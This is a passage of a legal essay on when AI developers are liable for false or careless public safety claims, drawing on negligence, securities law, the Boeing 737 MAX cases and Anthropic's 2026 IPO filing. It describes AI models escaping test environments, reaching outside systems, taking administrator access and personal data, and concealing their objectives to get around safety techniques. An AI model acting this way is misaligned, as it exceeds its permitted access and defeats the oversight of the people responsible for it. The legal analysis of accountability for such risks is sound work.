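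The audience for a public safety claim is even less determinate than Stern's lenders. Cardozo relied partly on *Jaillet v. Cashman*, in which a company that ran a stock ticker was not liable to a broker's customer for a careless report. Ballam, a business law scholar, writes that publishers relied on *Jaillet* for more than sixty years as protection against such suits. A developer's website has a similarly open audience, but the developer is describing its own product, has far better access to the facts than a newspaper would, and profits if readers believe it. The case for protecting the developer is therefore weaker, although the concern about unlimited damages remains.

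The fraud claim in *Ultramares* went back for a new trial. The auditors had certified, as a fact within their own knowledge, that the balance sheet matched the books. Cardozo held that someone who claims such knowledge is liable if the statement is false, even if he believed it, because fraud "includes the pretense of knowledge when knowledge there is none." This rule is stricter than the honest-belief test in *Derry*. It would matter for a sentence such as "Our models are tested in isolated environments under constant monitoring," which states a fact about the developer's own operations. "We believe our containment is adequate" is an opinion, and under *Ultramares* a careless but sincere opinion is not fraud.

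### Careless statements that cause physical harm

More people can sue when a careless statement causes physical harm than when it causes only financial loss. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania explained in 2024 that section 552 governs financial loss and section 311 of the same Restatement governs physical harm. Under section 311, a speaker who negligently gives false information is liable for physical harm that results when the listener reasonably acts on it. The victim may be the listener or anyone else the speaker should have expected the listener's action to endanger. Section 311 does not require a business transaction.

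The California Supreme Court applied this rule in *Garcia v. Superior Court* (1990), where a parole officer had allegedly reassured a woman about her safety from a parolee who later killed her. The court said the claim did not require a special relationship between the officer and the woman, because it concerned what he had told her and not merely a failure to act.

In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), school officials had written favourable references for a man despite complaints of sexual misconduct, and a student at his next school said he had molested her. She had not relied on the references herself, but the school that hired him had. According to an earlier appeals court ruling in the case, quoted by the legal research service Alexi, someone else's reliance is enough, and the injured person need not even know that the statement was made.

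A patient could use this reasoning if a hospital connected a model to its equipment because the developer had carelessly said that the model could not act outside set limits. It would be harder to use after an escape like the one at Hugging Face, where the damage was not physical and did not happen because someone acted on a safety claim. A victim of such an escape would do better to argue that the containment itself was negligent.

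### Reasonable grounds in California and England

California's Civil Code treats some careless statements as deceit. Section 1710 covers a false assertion of fact by someone with "no reasonable ground for believing it to be true." The plaintiff must prove the lack of reasonable grounds, but that is enough for liability even if the speaker was sincere. In *Derry*, it was only evidence of dishonesty. California courts also require a positive assertion, so a plaintiff would have to challenge the developer's sentence about isolated environments and could not rely only on its silence about the four runs. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), the state's highest court limited negligent misrepresentation claims against auditors to the group described in section 552.

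English law reverses the burden of proof when a false statement leads someone into a contract with the speaker. Under section 2(1) of the Misrepresentation Act 1967, the speaker is liable for the resulting loss unless they prove that they believed the statement on reasonable grounds until the contract was made. American securities law similarly makes directors liable for a false registration statement unless they prove that they made a reasonable investigation.

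*Howard Marine v Ogden* (1978) shows how demanding the English rule can be. A company hiring out barges told a customer that each could carry about 1,600 tonnes. Its manager relied on his memory of a figure in Lloyd's Register, the standard reference book, but the book was wrong. The correct figure, about 1,055 tonnes, was in shipping documents he had seen. Two of the three Court of Appeal judges held that the company had not proved reasonable grounds for believing its figure, because it gave no good reason for preferring the register to the documents.

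The motivated believer has a similar problem, since he preferred a guess about a logging error to the log itself. Under the English rule he would have to justify that choice, and he would lose if the evidence was evenly balanced. The burden of proof therefore matters especially for AI systems whose behaviour nobody can yet explain well. But the Act protects only people who contract with the speaker, so a member of the public who reads a safety claim cannot use it.

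### When the SEC can charge negligence

The SEC has its own negligence provisions in section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, which applies to the offer or sale of securities. In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), a brokerage manager learned that his salesmen were making false claims about a company's prospects and failed to stop them. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the first of section 17(a)'s three paragraphs, which forbids schemes "to defraud," requires scienter. The second forbids obtaining money or property through an untrue or misleading statement, and the third forbids practices that operate as a fraud on the buyer. The Court held that negligence is enough under these two paragraphs because they concern what was said and its effect on buyers.

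As in *Hochfelder*, the result depended on the wording Congress chose. Because most courts do not let private investors sue under section 17(a), the SEC can penalize a careless company without exposing it to claims from every shareholder. This is another answer to Cardozo's worry about unlimited liability, since a single public enforcer can seek a penalty that is not tied to investors' total losses.

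### Boeing's assurances about the 737 MAX

The SEC used the second and third paragraphs in 2022 against Boeing and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg. The case was not about AI, but it concerned public assurances that a complex, partly automated product was safe. Two 737 MAX planes had crashed, one flown by Lion Air in October 2018 and the other by Ethiopian Airlines in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, faulty data repeatedly triggered MCAS, software that pushed the plane's nose down.

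Cooley PubCo's *Boeing settles SEC antifraud charges* (2022) describes the SEC's findings. In November 2018, Boeing's internal Safety Review Board decided that unintended MCAS activation was an "airplane safety issue" that needed fixing. Boeing's engineers concluded that the company should redesign the software but that the planes could keep flying in the meantime. Senior executives, including Muilenburg, learned of the board's conclusions in mid-November.

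Boeing was preparing a press release at the same time, and some drafts mentioned the planned software update. Its share price had fallen by more than 11%, and Muilenburg complained in an email that the company was "playing defense" too much. He suggested removing the discussion of the redesign. The release of 27 November did not mention MCAS and assured passengers that the 737 MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies." The share price then rose by 4.8%.

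The other disputed statements came after the second crash. Boeing had reviewed the plane's certification and found that it had no document explaining why it had left MCAS out of the flight manuals. Its lawyers had found an internal chat in which an employee said he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)" about the system. Muilenburg knew about the chat, which the review team did not, and found it "concerning." He still told analysts in April 2019 that there had been no "surprise or gap" in the certification process.

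The SEC (2022) announced that Boeing would pay $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million, without admitting or denying its findings. It said they had "negligently violated" the antifraud rules, although it also said they knew about the ongoing safety issue when they gave the first assurance. Both findings can be true, because a person can know about a problem and still sincerely believe that the product is safe. Boeing's engineers had said that the planes could keep flying. Because the SEC charged negligence, it did not have to prove what Muilenburg had concluded from the facts. According to Cooley PubCo, the SEC also noted in its order that Boeing sold debt securities several times in 2019 without correcting its statements. This connected the statements to the sale of securities, as section 17(a) requires.

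### The investors' suits

Investors who sued under Rule 10b-5 had to allege scienter. In *In re The Boeing Company Aircraft Securities Litigation*, Judge Tharp (2022) dismissed their claims over Boeing's response to the Lion Air crash because they had not adequately alleged an intent to deceive, but he let them amend. He allowed claims over several statements after the second crash because Muilenburg had allegedly learned about the employee messages in February 2019. The SEC's settlement, announced a month after his ruling, did cover a statement about the first crash, Boeing's November 2018 press release.

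In 2024 a different judge ruled that the investors had adequately alleged knowing or reckless misstatements, and on 16 March 2026 he let them proceed as a class, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Investors Gain Class Status in 737 MAX Safety Suit* (2026). The class covers people who traded between 7 November 2018 and 18 October 2019. In May the federal appeals court in Chicago agreed to review the class ruling, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Wins Review of Investor Class Status in 737 Max Lawsuit* (2026).

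The appeal concerns how to measure damages, not what Muilenburg knew. By mid-November 2026, the investors were also arguing that the appeal was invalid because Boeing had filed it while a request for reconsideration was still pending (Perera, 2026, *Boeing Investors Say 7th Circ. Can't Hear Class Cert. Appeal*).

In a separate suit, investors challenged 89 statements about the two crashes and Boeing's response. Mondaq's *Northern District Of Illinois Narrows Securities Fraud Class Action* reports that the judge rejected most of these challenges in March 2026, many because the statements were too general to matter to a reasonable investor. He revived claims about Boeing's assurance that crews could handle the software fault with existing procedures. The investors had added allegations that the chief executive helped prepare a bulletin on the fault and was briefed before he spoke. Those details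 would have mattered less under a negligence standard, but the claims about vague statements would still have failed.

The two routes also differ in the amount of money at stake. The law firm Willkie (2026), which filed a brief supporting Boeing's appeal, says the investors in the class action claim more than $15 billion. Under the SEC's *Order Directing Disbursement of Fair Fund* (2026), harmed investors were to receive about $218 million from the settlements, including interest. That is about 1.5% of the class's claim, but the class has not yet proved its case.

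### Reasonable care when test methods are unsettled

It is harder to say what a careful AI developer would have done. Two competent teams may disagree about how to test whether a model will try to escape, or how many clean runs would justify calling an environment isolated. Even a sound test can miss a fault. If a model escapes in 1% of runs and the runs are independent, a reviewer who watches 100 runs has about a 37% chance of seeing no escape.

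But section 552 requires care in communicating information as well as obtaining it. A developer that doesn't know how to interpret its results can still describe them accurately. It could say that it recorded 4 outside connections in 400 runs and suspects, but has not confirmed, a logging error. That statement would be careful even if the suspicion later proved wrong. Negligence law therefore allows a developer to speak before resolving every uncertainty, as long as it doesn't sound surer than its evidence allows.

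Courts often start with what others in the industry do, but a defendant can follow common practice and still be negligent. The leading case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), decided by the federal appeals court in New York. Two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey. Neither had a working radio receiver, so their crews missed weather reports that would have led a prudent captain to seek shelter. Although most tug owners did not supply radios, Judge Learned Hand held that the tugs were unseaworthy, because reliable sets were available at small cost and "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting them.

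By the same reasoning, AI developers could not defend weak checks merely by pointing out that their competitors' checks are equally weak. This would not make every new safety test compulsory, because an experimental test may be expensive and unreliable. Hand later expressed the idea as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which a precaution is required if B < P × L, where B is its cost, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Having an engineer trace four unexpected connections would cost little, so even a small chance of a serious escape would justify it. The formula is less useful for less obvious precautions, since there may be no good estimate of P.

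A court would also have evidence about how the developer arrived at its claim. It could consider:

- which tests the developer ran, and whether they could have shown the claim to be false;
- whether staff recorded contrary results, and what anyone did to explain them;
- whether outside reviewers were independent and saw the relevant records;
- whether the wording expressed more confidence than the results supported; and
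- how quickly the developer corrected the claim once it learned of a problem.

In *Ultramares*, the auditors said they had checked about 200 invoices by sampling, but they did not claim to have looked at any of the 17 behind the fictitious entry. Cardozo thought sampling was very likely sufficient for ordinary accounts, but not for an entry the auditors already had reason to question. Likewise, 396 clean runs would not excuse a developer from investigating the other four.

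Outside review may also be less reliable than it seems. Boeing showed drafts of its 2018 press release to two federal agencies. According to Cooley PubCo, an official at one of them complained only after publication that the release omitted some facts and highlighted others.

Negligence is also easier to apply than fraud when different people in a company know different things. Boeing's review team did not have the employee chat. A court could ask whether a careful company would have given it to them, without having to find one person who knew everything. Cardozo likewise held that the accounting firm was responsible for the work it had delegated to its staff.

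### Judging care after the outcome is known

A serious objection to the negligence standard is that courts usually apply it after something has gone wrong, and people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was (hindsight bias). The four log entries may seem like an obvious warning after an escape even if they looked like minor noise before it.

Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested whether hindsight affects judgments of negligence in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). One group of participants decided whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Another group learned that the city had not taken the precaution and that a flood had followed. They then decided whether the city had been negligent. Both groups received the same background evidence and were told that the precaution was justified if the chance of a flood was above 10%. Only 24% of the first group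 would have taken the precaution, but 57% of the second group found the city negligent. The researchers told a third group to think about how events might have turned out differently, but the instruction had no significant effect.

Part of the difference may come from the groups' different tasks. The first group was planning how to spend public money, while the second was deciding whether a city should pay for damage that had already happened, so sympathy for the victim may have influenced some answers. But the second group also gave higher estimates of the flood's probability, as one would expect if hindsight affected its judgment.

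Later studies found similar effects in other settings. In a 1999 study by Reid Hastie, David Schkade and John Payne about a train derailment, about a third of the people who judged the risk beforehand thought it serious enough to stop the railroad operating, while about two-thirds of those who knew of the accident would have held the railroad liable for punitive damages. Chris Guthrie, Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich (2001) found that federal magistrate judges who learned how an appeal had ended were more likely to say that result had been the most predictable.

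The same three researchers reported a more encouraging result in 2011. Judges who knew that a police search had found evidence were about as likely to call the search lawful as judges who did not know the result. This may be because judges can rely on detailed case law about what to consider when they review a search. Nothing similar exists yet for AI safety tests, so hindsight may influence judges more when they review those tests.

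Courts could reduce hindsight bias by relying on records from before the incident. Test plans, logs and internal messages would show what the developer knew and which doubts its staff raised, although the jury would still read them knowing what happened later. A court could also ask experts to assess the records before telling them about the incident, or split the trial so that jurors decide whether the developer was careful before they hear how much damage followed. The jurors would still learn that the claim was false, but perhaps not that the consequences were catastrophic. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 helps a little by preventing a plaintiff from using a later safety improvement to prove negligence.

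None of these measures fully solves the problem. A rule that relies heavily on written records may favour a developer whose staff write reassuring memos, or discourage staff from writing down their worries. Courts can respond by treating a missing record as evidence of carelessness if a reasonable developer would have kept one.

### The four speakers

The liar is liable for negligence as well as fraud. A plaintiff may prefer to prove only negligence, because liability insurance often covers careless statements but not deliberate fraud. The avoider also has little defence, because a reasonable speaker would read an available report on the tests before describing them to the public. The plaintiff does not have to prove what the avoider suspected the report contained.

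A negligence standard changes the motivated believer's position most. His belief in the logging error is no defence unless he had reasonable grounds for it, and he did nothing to test it. If an engineer had briefly looked at the log and agreed with him, a court would have to decide whether that was enough, which might depend on whether the engineer examined the network records or merely offered an opinion. But the court would be judging what he and the engineer did, which is easier to establish than how much doubt he still had.

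The careful speaker should win, because he commissioned a sound check and had no sign that it had missed anything. His main risk is that a jury, knowing about the escape, will decide that a reasonable developer would have ordered one more test. That risk is greater when there are no agreed methods to compare his check against. It is greater still if he has to prove that his grounds were reasonable, as he would under the English Act.

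## Registration statements: liability without proof of fault

Under the English Misrepresentation Act, a speaker has a defence if he proves that he had reasonable grounds for what he said. Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933 gives no such defence to a company selling its shares to the public. The company (the issuer) must first file a registration statement with the SEC describing its business, finances and risks. If the statement contains a material falsehood when it takes effect, the issuer is liable to buyers of the shares, even if everyone who worked on it was honest and careful.

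The Act's drafters borrowed from the English law on prospectuses. Section 11 gives directors, but not the issuer, a defence of reasonable belief much like the English one.

### What a buyer has to prove

A buyer must show that his shares came from the offering that the registration statement covered. He must also show that the document contained an untrue statement of a material fact, or omitted a material fact that SEC rules required or that was needed to keep the rest from misleading readers. He doesn't have to prove scienter or even carelessness. He usually doesn't have to prove reliance either, so he can sue even if he never opened the document. The main exception is that people who buy after the issuer has published earnings for a full year following the offering must prove that they relied on the false statement. A buyer loses if the defendants show that he knew the truth when he bought.

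The U.S. Supreme Court described this standard in *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983). Texas International Speedway sold about $4.4 million of securities in 1969 to build a racetrack and went bankrupt about a year later. Buyers sued its accountants and others for fraud under Rule 10b-5. The accountants argued that anyone who could have sued under section 11 could not also use the fraud rule. Justice Marshall disagreed, because the two provisions serve different purposes. Under section 11, he wrote, an issuer's liability is "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements", but the provision covers only registered offerings and a fixed list of defendants. Rule 10b-5 covers far more people and transactions, but the investor must prove scienter.

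The defendants under section 11 are the issuer, everyone who signed the registration statement, every director, the underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) and any expert who agreed to be named as the source of part of the document. The chief executive and chief financial officer must sign it. A safety researcher who drafted the passage on testing would not be liable under section 11 unless she signed the statement or agreed to be named as an expert.

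### Due diligence

Everyone on that list except the issuer can escape liability by proving due diligence. A director has to show that, after a reasonable investigation, he had reasonable grounds to believe the statement was true and did believe it. The Act measures reasonableness by the care a prudent person would take in managing their own property. This is a negligence standard with the burden of proof reversed, so a director who cannot show what he checked will probably lose.

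*Escott v. BarChris Construction* (1968), a decision of a federal trial court in New York, shows how much checking the defence requires. BarChris, which built bowling alleys, sold bonds to the public in May 1961 and filed for bankruptcy in October 1962. Its registration statement had made the business look healthier than it was. The underwriters' lawyers had questioned the managers but had not compared their answers with the company's contracts and records. Judge McLean held that the underwriters had to verify what the managers told them, and so had not made a reasonable investigation. He was nearly as strict with Auslander, an outside director who had joined the board about a month before the offering and relied on the officers' assurances. McLean excused him only for the figures the auditors had certified.

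Auslander escaped part of the liability because a lighter rule applies to material that comes from a named expert. A director has to prove only that he did not believe that material was untrue and had no reasonable ground to think so. He doesn't have to investigate it himself.

AI developers could use this rule by naming an outside safety evaluator as an expert. The directors would then have an easier defence, and the evaluator would be liable for its own part unless it could prove due diligence. But experts can refuse to be named. In 2010 Congress removed an exemption that had protected credit rating agencies from section 11, and the main agencies then refused to let issuers name them in registration statements. The market for new asset-backed bonds stalled until the SEC agreed to let issuers leave the ratings out. Safety evaluators would have more reason to refuse, because they are much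 smaller and their methods are less settled.

### How much the issuer can lose

Strict liability would be hard to defend if damages were open-ended, but Section 11 limits them with a formula. The stock market debut of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, shows how the formula works. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026 (AP, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). Trading opened the next day at $111.50, and the company and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares for $81.3 billion (Moran, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, 2026).

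A buyer's damages are the price paid, up to the offering price, minus what the buyer sold the shares for or what they were worth at the time of the suit. Someone who paid $83 and sold at $60 could claim up to $23 a share. Someone who paid $111.50 on the first morning and sold at $60 could also claim only $23, because the formula ignores anything paid above the $83 offering price. If that second buyer sold at $90, they could claim nothing. All the buyers of those 980 million shares could together recover at most about $81.3 billion, and only if the shares became worthless.

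The price cap makes the remedy resemble a refund. The issuer received the buyers' money and, if the document was false, charged too much, so it seems fair for it to return the excess even if no one was at fault. The comparison is slightly loose for Anthropic because it would also be liable for the shares sold by existing shareholders, who received the money for them. Anthropic sold about 956 million of the shares itself and expected about $79.4 billion from them, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

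Defendants can reduce the damages by proving that something else caused part of the fall in price. This reverses the burden under Rule 10b-5, where *Dura* requires the investor to connect the loss to the falsehood. The defence could matter a great deal for safety claims, because one developer's accident may lower the share prices of all developers. Anthropic warned in its filing that a serious incident "involving any frontier AI" could damage the whole industry's reputation, as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. If the shares fell by $23 and Anthropic proved that a rival's accident caused $15 of the fall, a buyer at the offering price would recover $8.

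To sue under section 11, buyers must also be able to trace their shares to the allegedly false registration statement, as a unanimous Supreme Court held in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023). Fiyyaz Pirani had bought shares in the messaging company Slack on the day it went public and in the months afterwards. Slack had listed existing shares directly on the exchange, so 118 million registered shares and 165 million unregistered ones were available for sale from the start, and Pirani could not show which kind he had bought.

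Tracing is usually easier after a traditional offering, because existing shareholders typically agree not to sell for about six months, and until then every share on the market is registered. But Anthropic's employees, other than the founders, could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, and shareholders could sell about 3.6 billion shares before the usual 180 days were up, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). People who received shares from the underwriters at $83 should have little difficulty tracing them. Someone who bought on the exchange may have received an employee's share instead, and a high probability that the share was registered may not be enough. In *Krim v. pcOrder.com* (2005), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi rejected a statistical tracing argument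 even though, for one purchase, more than 99% of the shares on the market had come from the offering.

Buyers must also sue within a year of when they discovered, or should have discovered, the falsehood, and no more than three years after the offering. For Anthropic's shares, the three-year limit ends in November 2029, so buyers could not sue under section 11 over a false safety claim that nobody noticed until 2030.

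Reports of the listing mention no investor suit over the registration statement. Moran notes that Anthropic faces a suit from advocacy organisations, which allege that it and other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. That suit concerns the models, not what Anthropic told investors. Investors who paid $83 would have had no damages to claim while the shares traded above that price.

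### Three safety statements in Anthropic's filing

Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. On the cover, the company noted that no regulator had "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus" and that the information might still change. It amended the filing on 2 November, and Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) dates the final prospectus to 18 November. Section 11 applies to the version in effect when the shares went on sale, so a buyer challenging any of the October statements below would first have to check that it was still in that version.

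The Supreme Court set the rule for opinions in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). An opinion is untrue only if the speaker doesn't hold it or it contains a false fact. It can also mislead if the issuer leaves out facts about what it knew or how it inquired, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would take from the opinion. A 1995 statute protects many forward-looking statements from private suits, but not those made in an initial public offering.

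During safety tests, four Anthropic models reached real computer systems outside their test environments. Anthropic disclosed that the sessions lasted 10 to 34 hours and that a testing partner had mistakenly left internet access on (*Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*, Hindustan Times, 2026). If one session had actually lasted 60 hours and the difference was material, Anthropic would be liable for misstating a past fact, even if the partner had supplied the wrong figure and Anthropic had taken reasonable steps to check it.

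Anthropic also stated that it had found no evidence that the models deliberately tried to escape human oversight. That is a statement of fact about what the company found. If one of its engineers had recorded such evidence in a file that the drafters never saw, the statement would probably be false, and a buyer would not have to show whose knowledge counts as the company's, a question on which courts disagree. If the evidence were first found in 2027, Anthropic's statement would still have been true when the registration statement took effect. The buyer would then have to argue that the statement misled investors by implying a more thorough search than Anthropic had made.

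Anthropic said in its IPO filing that it has strict guardrails and trusted access programs designed to block misuse, according to a paraphrase in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). If a criminal later got past the guardrails, that alone would not make the statement untrue, because whether a guardrail is strict is largely a matter of opinion and a safeguard designed to block misuse can still fail. But whether the access programs exist is a matter of fact, so Anthropic would be liable if they did not.

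A buyer would have a better case if Anthropic had left out test results showing that a common technique defeated the guardrails. A reader who sees "strict guardrails" might reasonably assume that the company has no such results. Anthropic could respond that it also told investors there was "no assurance that our efforts will be successful", as quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). But readers warned only that safeguards may fail would not know that a common technique had already defeated them.

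Section 11 is considerably less strict for judgements like this one, because the court has to ask what the issuer knew and how it reached its view. Those questions are close to the ones it would ask in a negligence case. Many important safety claims are judgements, so section 11 gives developers more room for honest error than the phrase "virtually absolute" suggests.

Anthropic warned investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. It said that its ability to measure their alignment (roughly, whether they pursue the goals their developers intend) "may decline as a result". Nolan (2026) quotes the passage in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. If that ability declines in 2028, the warning will have been accurate, so buyers will have no claim.

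The warning would be misleading if the decline had already happened when the registration statement took effect. In 2023 the federal appeals court in San Francisco let investors pursue a similar argument against Facebook. Facebook had warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data, but the investors alleged that it already knew the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. Because they were suing for fraud, the investors also had to allege scienter. A section 11 plaintiff would have to show only that the event had happened, that it was material and that the warning misleadingly presented it as a mere possibility.

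### Do strict rules produce long warnings?

Critics of strict liability often complain that it makes issuers write long warnings instead of informative ones. This is plausible because adding a warning takes only a sentence and may defeat a later claim that the issuer left something out, whereas a precise statement about how well a safeguard works could turn out to be false. A sensible lawyer would therefore add general warnings and remove confident details.

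At first sight, Anthropic's filing fits this prediction. According to Boston 25 News, 93 of its 335 pages are risk factors, the section in which an issuer lists what could go wrong. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) puts them at about 30% of the text. Hindustan Times reported that the public version contained more risk disclosures than a confidential draft Reuters had seen earlier.

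However, SpaceX sold shares under the same law in June 2026, and its risk list took up only 38 of more than 250 pages. Section 11 therefore cannot explain why the two companies' lists differ in length. It might explain why both are long, but SEC rules require issuers to discuss their material risks whatever the liability standard. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, also says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

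Critics disagree about how informative the 93 pages are. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) concluded that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He complained that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated most alignment problems as ordinary ones and wanted to sound like a normal company. By contrast, The New York Times' *A Human Reads the Anthropic I.P.O. Filing* (2026) called Anthropic's willingness to discuss existential risk in the prospectus unparalleled.

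Both descriptions can be right, because a document can name a danger openly without saying how likely it is. Anthropic told investors that AI systems "could" pose catastrophic or existential risks. According to Nolan, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has elsewhere put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. An investor would learn more from a number like that, but a plaintiff could also challenge it more easily than "could", which would be very hard to prove false. The plaintiff could ask what the number was based on and whether colleagues had given higher ones.

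Chakravorti also objects that Anthropic described harms only in terms of their effect on the company. He writes that the filing mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of workers' skills. This focus has little to do with strict liability, because a registration statement exists to inform people who might buy the shares, and an issuer liable only for fraud would also write it for them. But another of his examples supports the complaint about defensive drafting. He notes that the company listed, among the risks to its business, the chance that opponents in court would quote its own public comments on the dangers of AI.

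The filing also contains facts that a cautious lawyer might have preferred to omit. Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed training a new model for more than a month to improve its security, and it described how one model found a stored password, gained administrator access to an outside system and obtained someone's personal data. Section 11 encourages this kind of disclosure because an issuer can be liable for leaving out a material event as well as for misdescribing it. Strict liability therefore probably pushes issuers to report bad events that have already happened and to hedge their predictions.

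Research on risk factors gives the complaint only partial support. In *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (2014), John Campbell and colleagues found that companies facing greater risk disclosed more risk factors and that investors used this information in pricing shares. Detail also seems to matter. In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (2016), Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu counted specific items such as names, places and amounts. They found that the market reacted more strongly to filings with more of these items and that analysts could better assess the company's risk.

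Two other studies reached different conclusions about how the threat of lawsuits affects risk disclosures. In *Carrot or Stick?* (2016), Karen Nelson and Adam Pritchard compared companies before and after the SEC made risk factors compulsory in annual reports in 2005. While disclosure was voluntary, companies with a higher risk of litigation listed more risks, updated the wording more often and wrote more readably. In *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?* (2019), Anne Beatty, Lin Cheng and Haiwen Zhang found that investors reacted less to warnings about access to finance after the 2008 financial crisis. They suggested that fear of litigation had led companies to list unimportant risks.

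These four studies mostly concern annual reports, where investors usually have to prove scienter. Companies evidently write long and partly uninformative warnings under a fraud standard too, so strict liability cannot be the only cause. Kathleen Hanley and Gerard Hoberg studied offerings directly in *The Information Content of IPO Prospectuses* (2010). They separated text that resembled other recent prospectuses from text specific to the issuer, and found that issuers with more issuer-specific text set offering prices closer to the price at which the shares then traded. But all of these issuers were subject to section 11, so the study cannot show what they would have written under another standard.

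Strict liability for the registration statement may also lead issuers to make their confident claims elsewhere. Rules on publicity before an offering limit those other statements, and Anthropic cited them when it declined to answer questions from the Los Angeles Times. On the day trading began, Amodei published a message promising that Anthropic would train and release models only as fast as it could become confident of their safety, and that it would "not bend to either business or political pressure", as Hindustan Times reported. thezvi had read the filing as saying that Anthropic would not slow down on its own beyond accepting outside evaluators. The message gives a stronger assurance than the filing, but it is not part of the registration statement, so an investor suing over it would have to use Rule 10b-5 and prove scienter.

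### The English split

England has used a reversed burden for prospectuses since the Directors Liability Act 1890, which Parliament passed the year after *Derry*. The Act made directors and promoters compensate people who bought shares relying on a prospectus that contained an untrue statement. Directors and promoters could avoid liability by proving that they had reasonable grounds to believe the statement and did believe it until the company allotted the shares. They could also rely on a fair account of an expert's report unless they had no reasonable ground to think the expert competent.

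Section 90 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 kept this approach and applied it to the issuer as well as the directors. An issuer is not liable if it made reasonable enquiries and reasonably believed that the statement was true. In the example of the 60-hour test session, an English issuer that had properly checked its partner's figure would not be liable. The new regulations that have governed prospectuses since January 2026 keep this basic standard but require proof of knowledge or recklessness for certain forward-looking statements, which makes English law more lenient than section 11 on predictions too.

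A more lenient rule applies to what a company publishes after its shares are trading, such as annual and half-yearly reports. Under section 90A, the issuer is liable only if one of its senior managers knew the statement was untrue or misleading, or was reckless about whether it was. For an omission, the manager must have known the omission was a dishonest concealment. Investors must also prove they reasonably relied on what the company published. In the litigation over Hewlett-Packard's purchase of the software company Autonomy, the High Court gave "reckless" in section 90A the same meaning as in *Derry*, so a company is not liable for a careless statement that its managers honestly believed.

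Paul Davies, a law professor, defended this split in the *Davies Review of Issuer Liability* (2007), which the Treasury had commissioned. When a company sells new shares, it receives the buyers' money, and compensation returns part of it. When investors later trade with each other, the company receives nothing, so its current shareholders, who did nothing wrong, bear the cost of compensating people who paid too much. The people who sold at the inflated price keep their gains.

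Davies also worried that liability for negligence would make regular reports worse. Companies have to publish them quickly, and he thought managers and their lawyers would check every sentence, delay bad news and write blandly. He preferred to leave careless reporting to the regulator, which could fine a company without setting off many investor suits.

His argument about speed applies well to AI safety. A developer preparing a prospectus has months to investigate its test records, but one that finds a dangerous fault in a released model may need to warn people the same day. His argument about who received the money applies less well. A false safety claim in an annual report can benefit a developer by winning customers or lowering its borrowing costs, even though the developer sells no shares that day.

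### The four speakers under section 11

Suppose the invented developer puts its sentence about isolated environments in its registration statement, and the four escapes make that sentence materially misleading. The developer is liable to buyers no matter which of the four speakers approved it. The differences between the speakers affect only the liability of the people who signed the registration statement or sat on the board.

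If the liar is a director, he did not believe the sentence and so has no defence. The avoider may have believed it, but a director who declines to read an available report on the tests has not made a reasonable investigation. The motivated believer read the report and was sincere, but he would have to prove that blaming a logging error was reasonable. He would almost certainly fail, because he tested nothing.

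The careful speaker can avoid personal liability by showing that he commissioned an outside check and had no reason to doubt it. His company still has to pay, even though he did everything a reasonable director should have done. That result is easier to accept because each buyer's claim is capped, as in the $83 example, and because the company used a misleading sentence to help sell its shares.

His company would have a better chance if he had written "We believe our containment is adequate" and the check supported that belief. But if someone else at the company, such as the evaluation team, already had the report on the four runs, buyers could argue that the company left out something it knew, and his ignorance would not help it much.

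## Consumer protection law and California's case against OpenAI

Section 11 covers a single document, and only people who bought the shares can sue under it. Most safety claims appear on websites and in technical reports, which customers and the general public read. Consumer protection law covers many of these claims and, like Section 11, requires no proof of fault in its basic form. Under consumer protection law, though, a public official often brings the case, and the judge can adjust the remedy to how badly the company behaved.

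### Deception without intent

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. The California Supreme Court explained in *Committee on Children's Television v. General Foods* (1983) that a practice is "fraudulent" under the UCL if it is likely to deceive members of the public. In *In re Tobacco II Cases* (2009), the court added that a plaintiff seeking an injunction does not have to prove the usual elements of fraud, such as the speaker's knowledge that the statement was false. Private plaintiffs must still have lost money or property because of the practice, but the Attorney General can sue without finding anyone who did.

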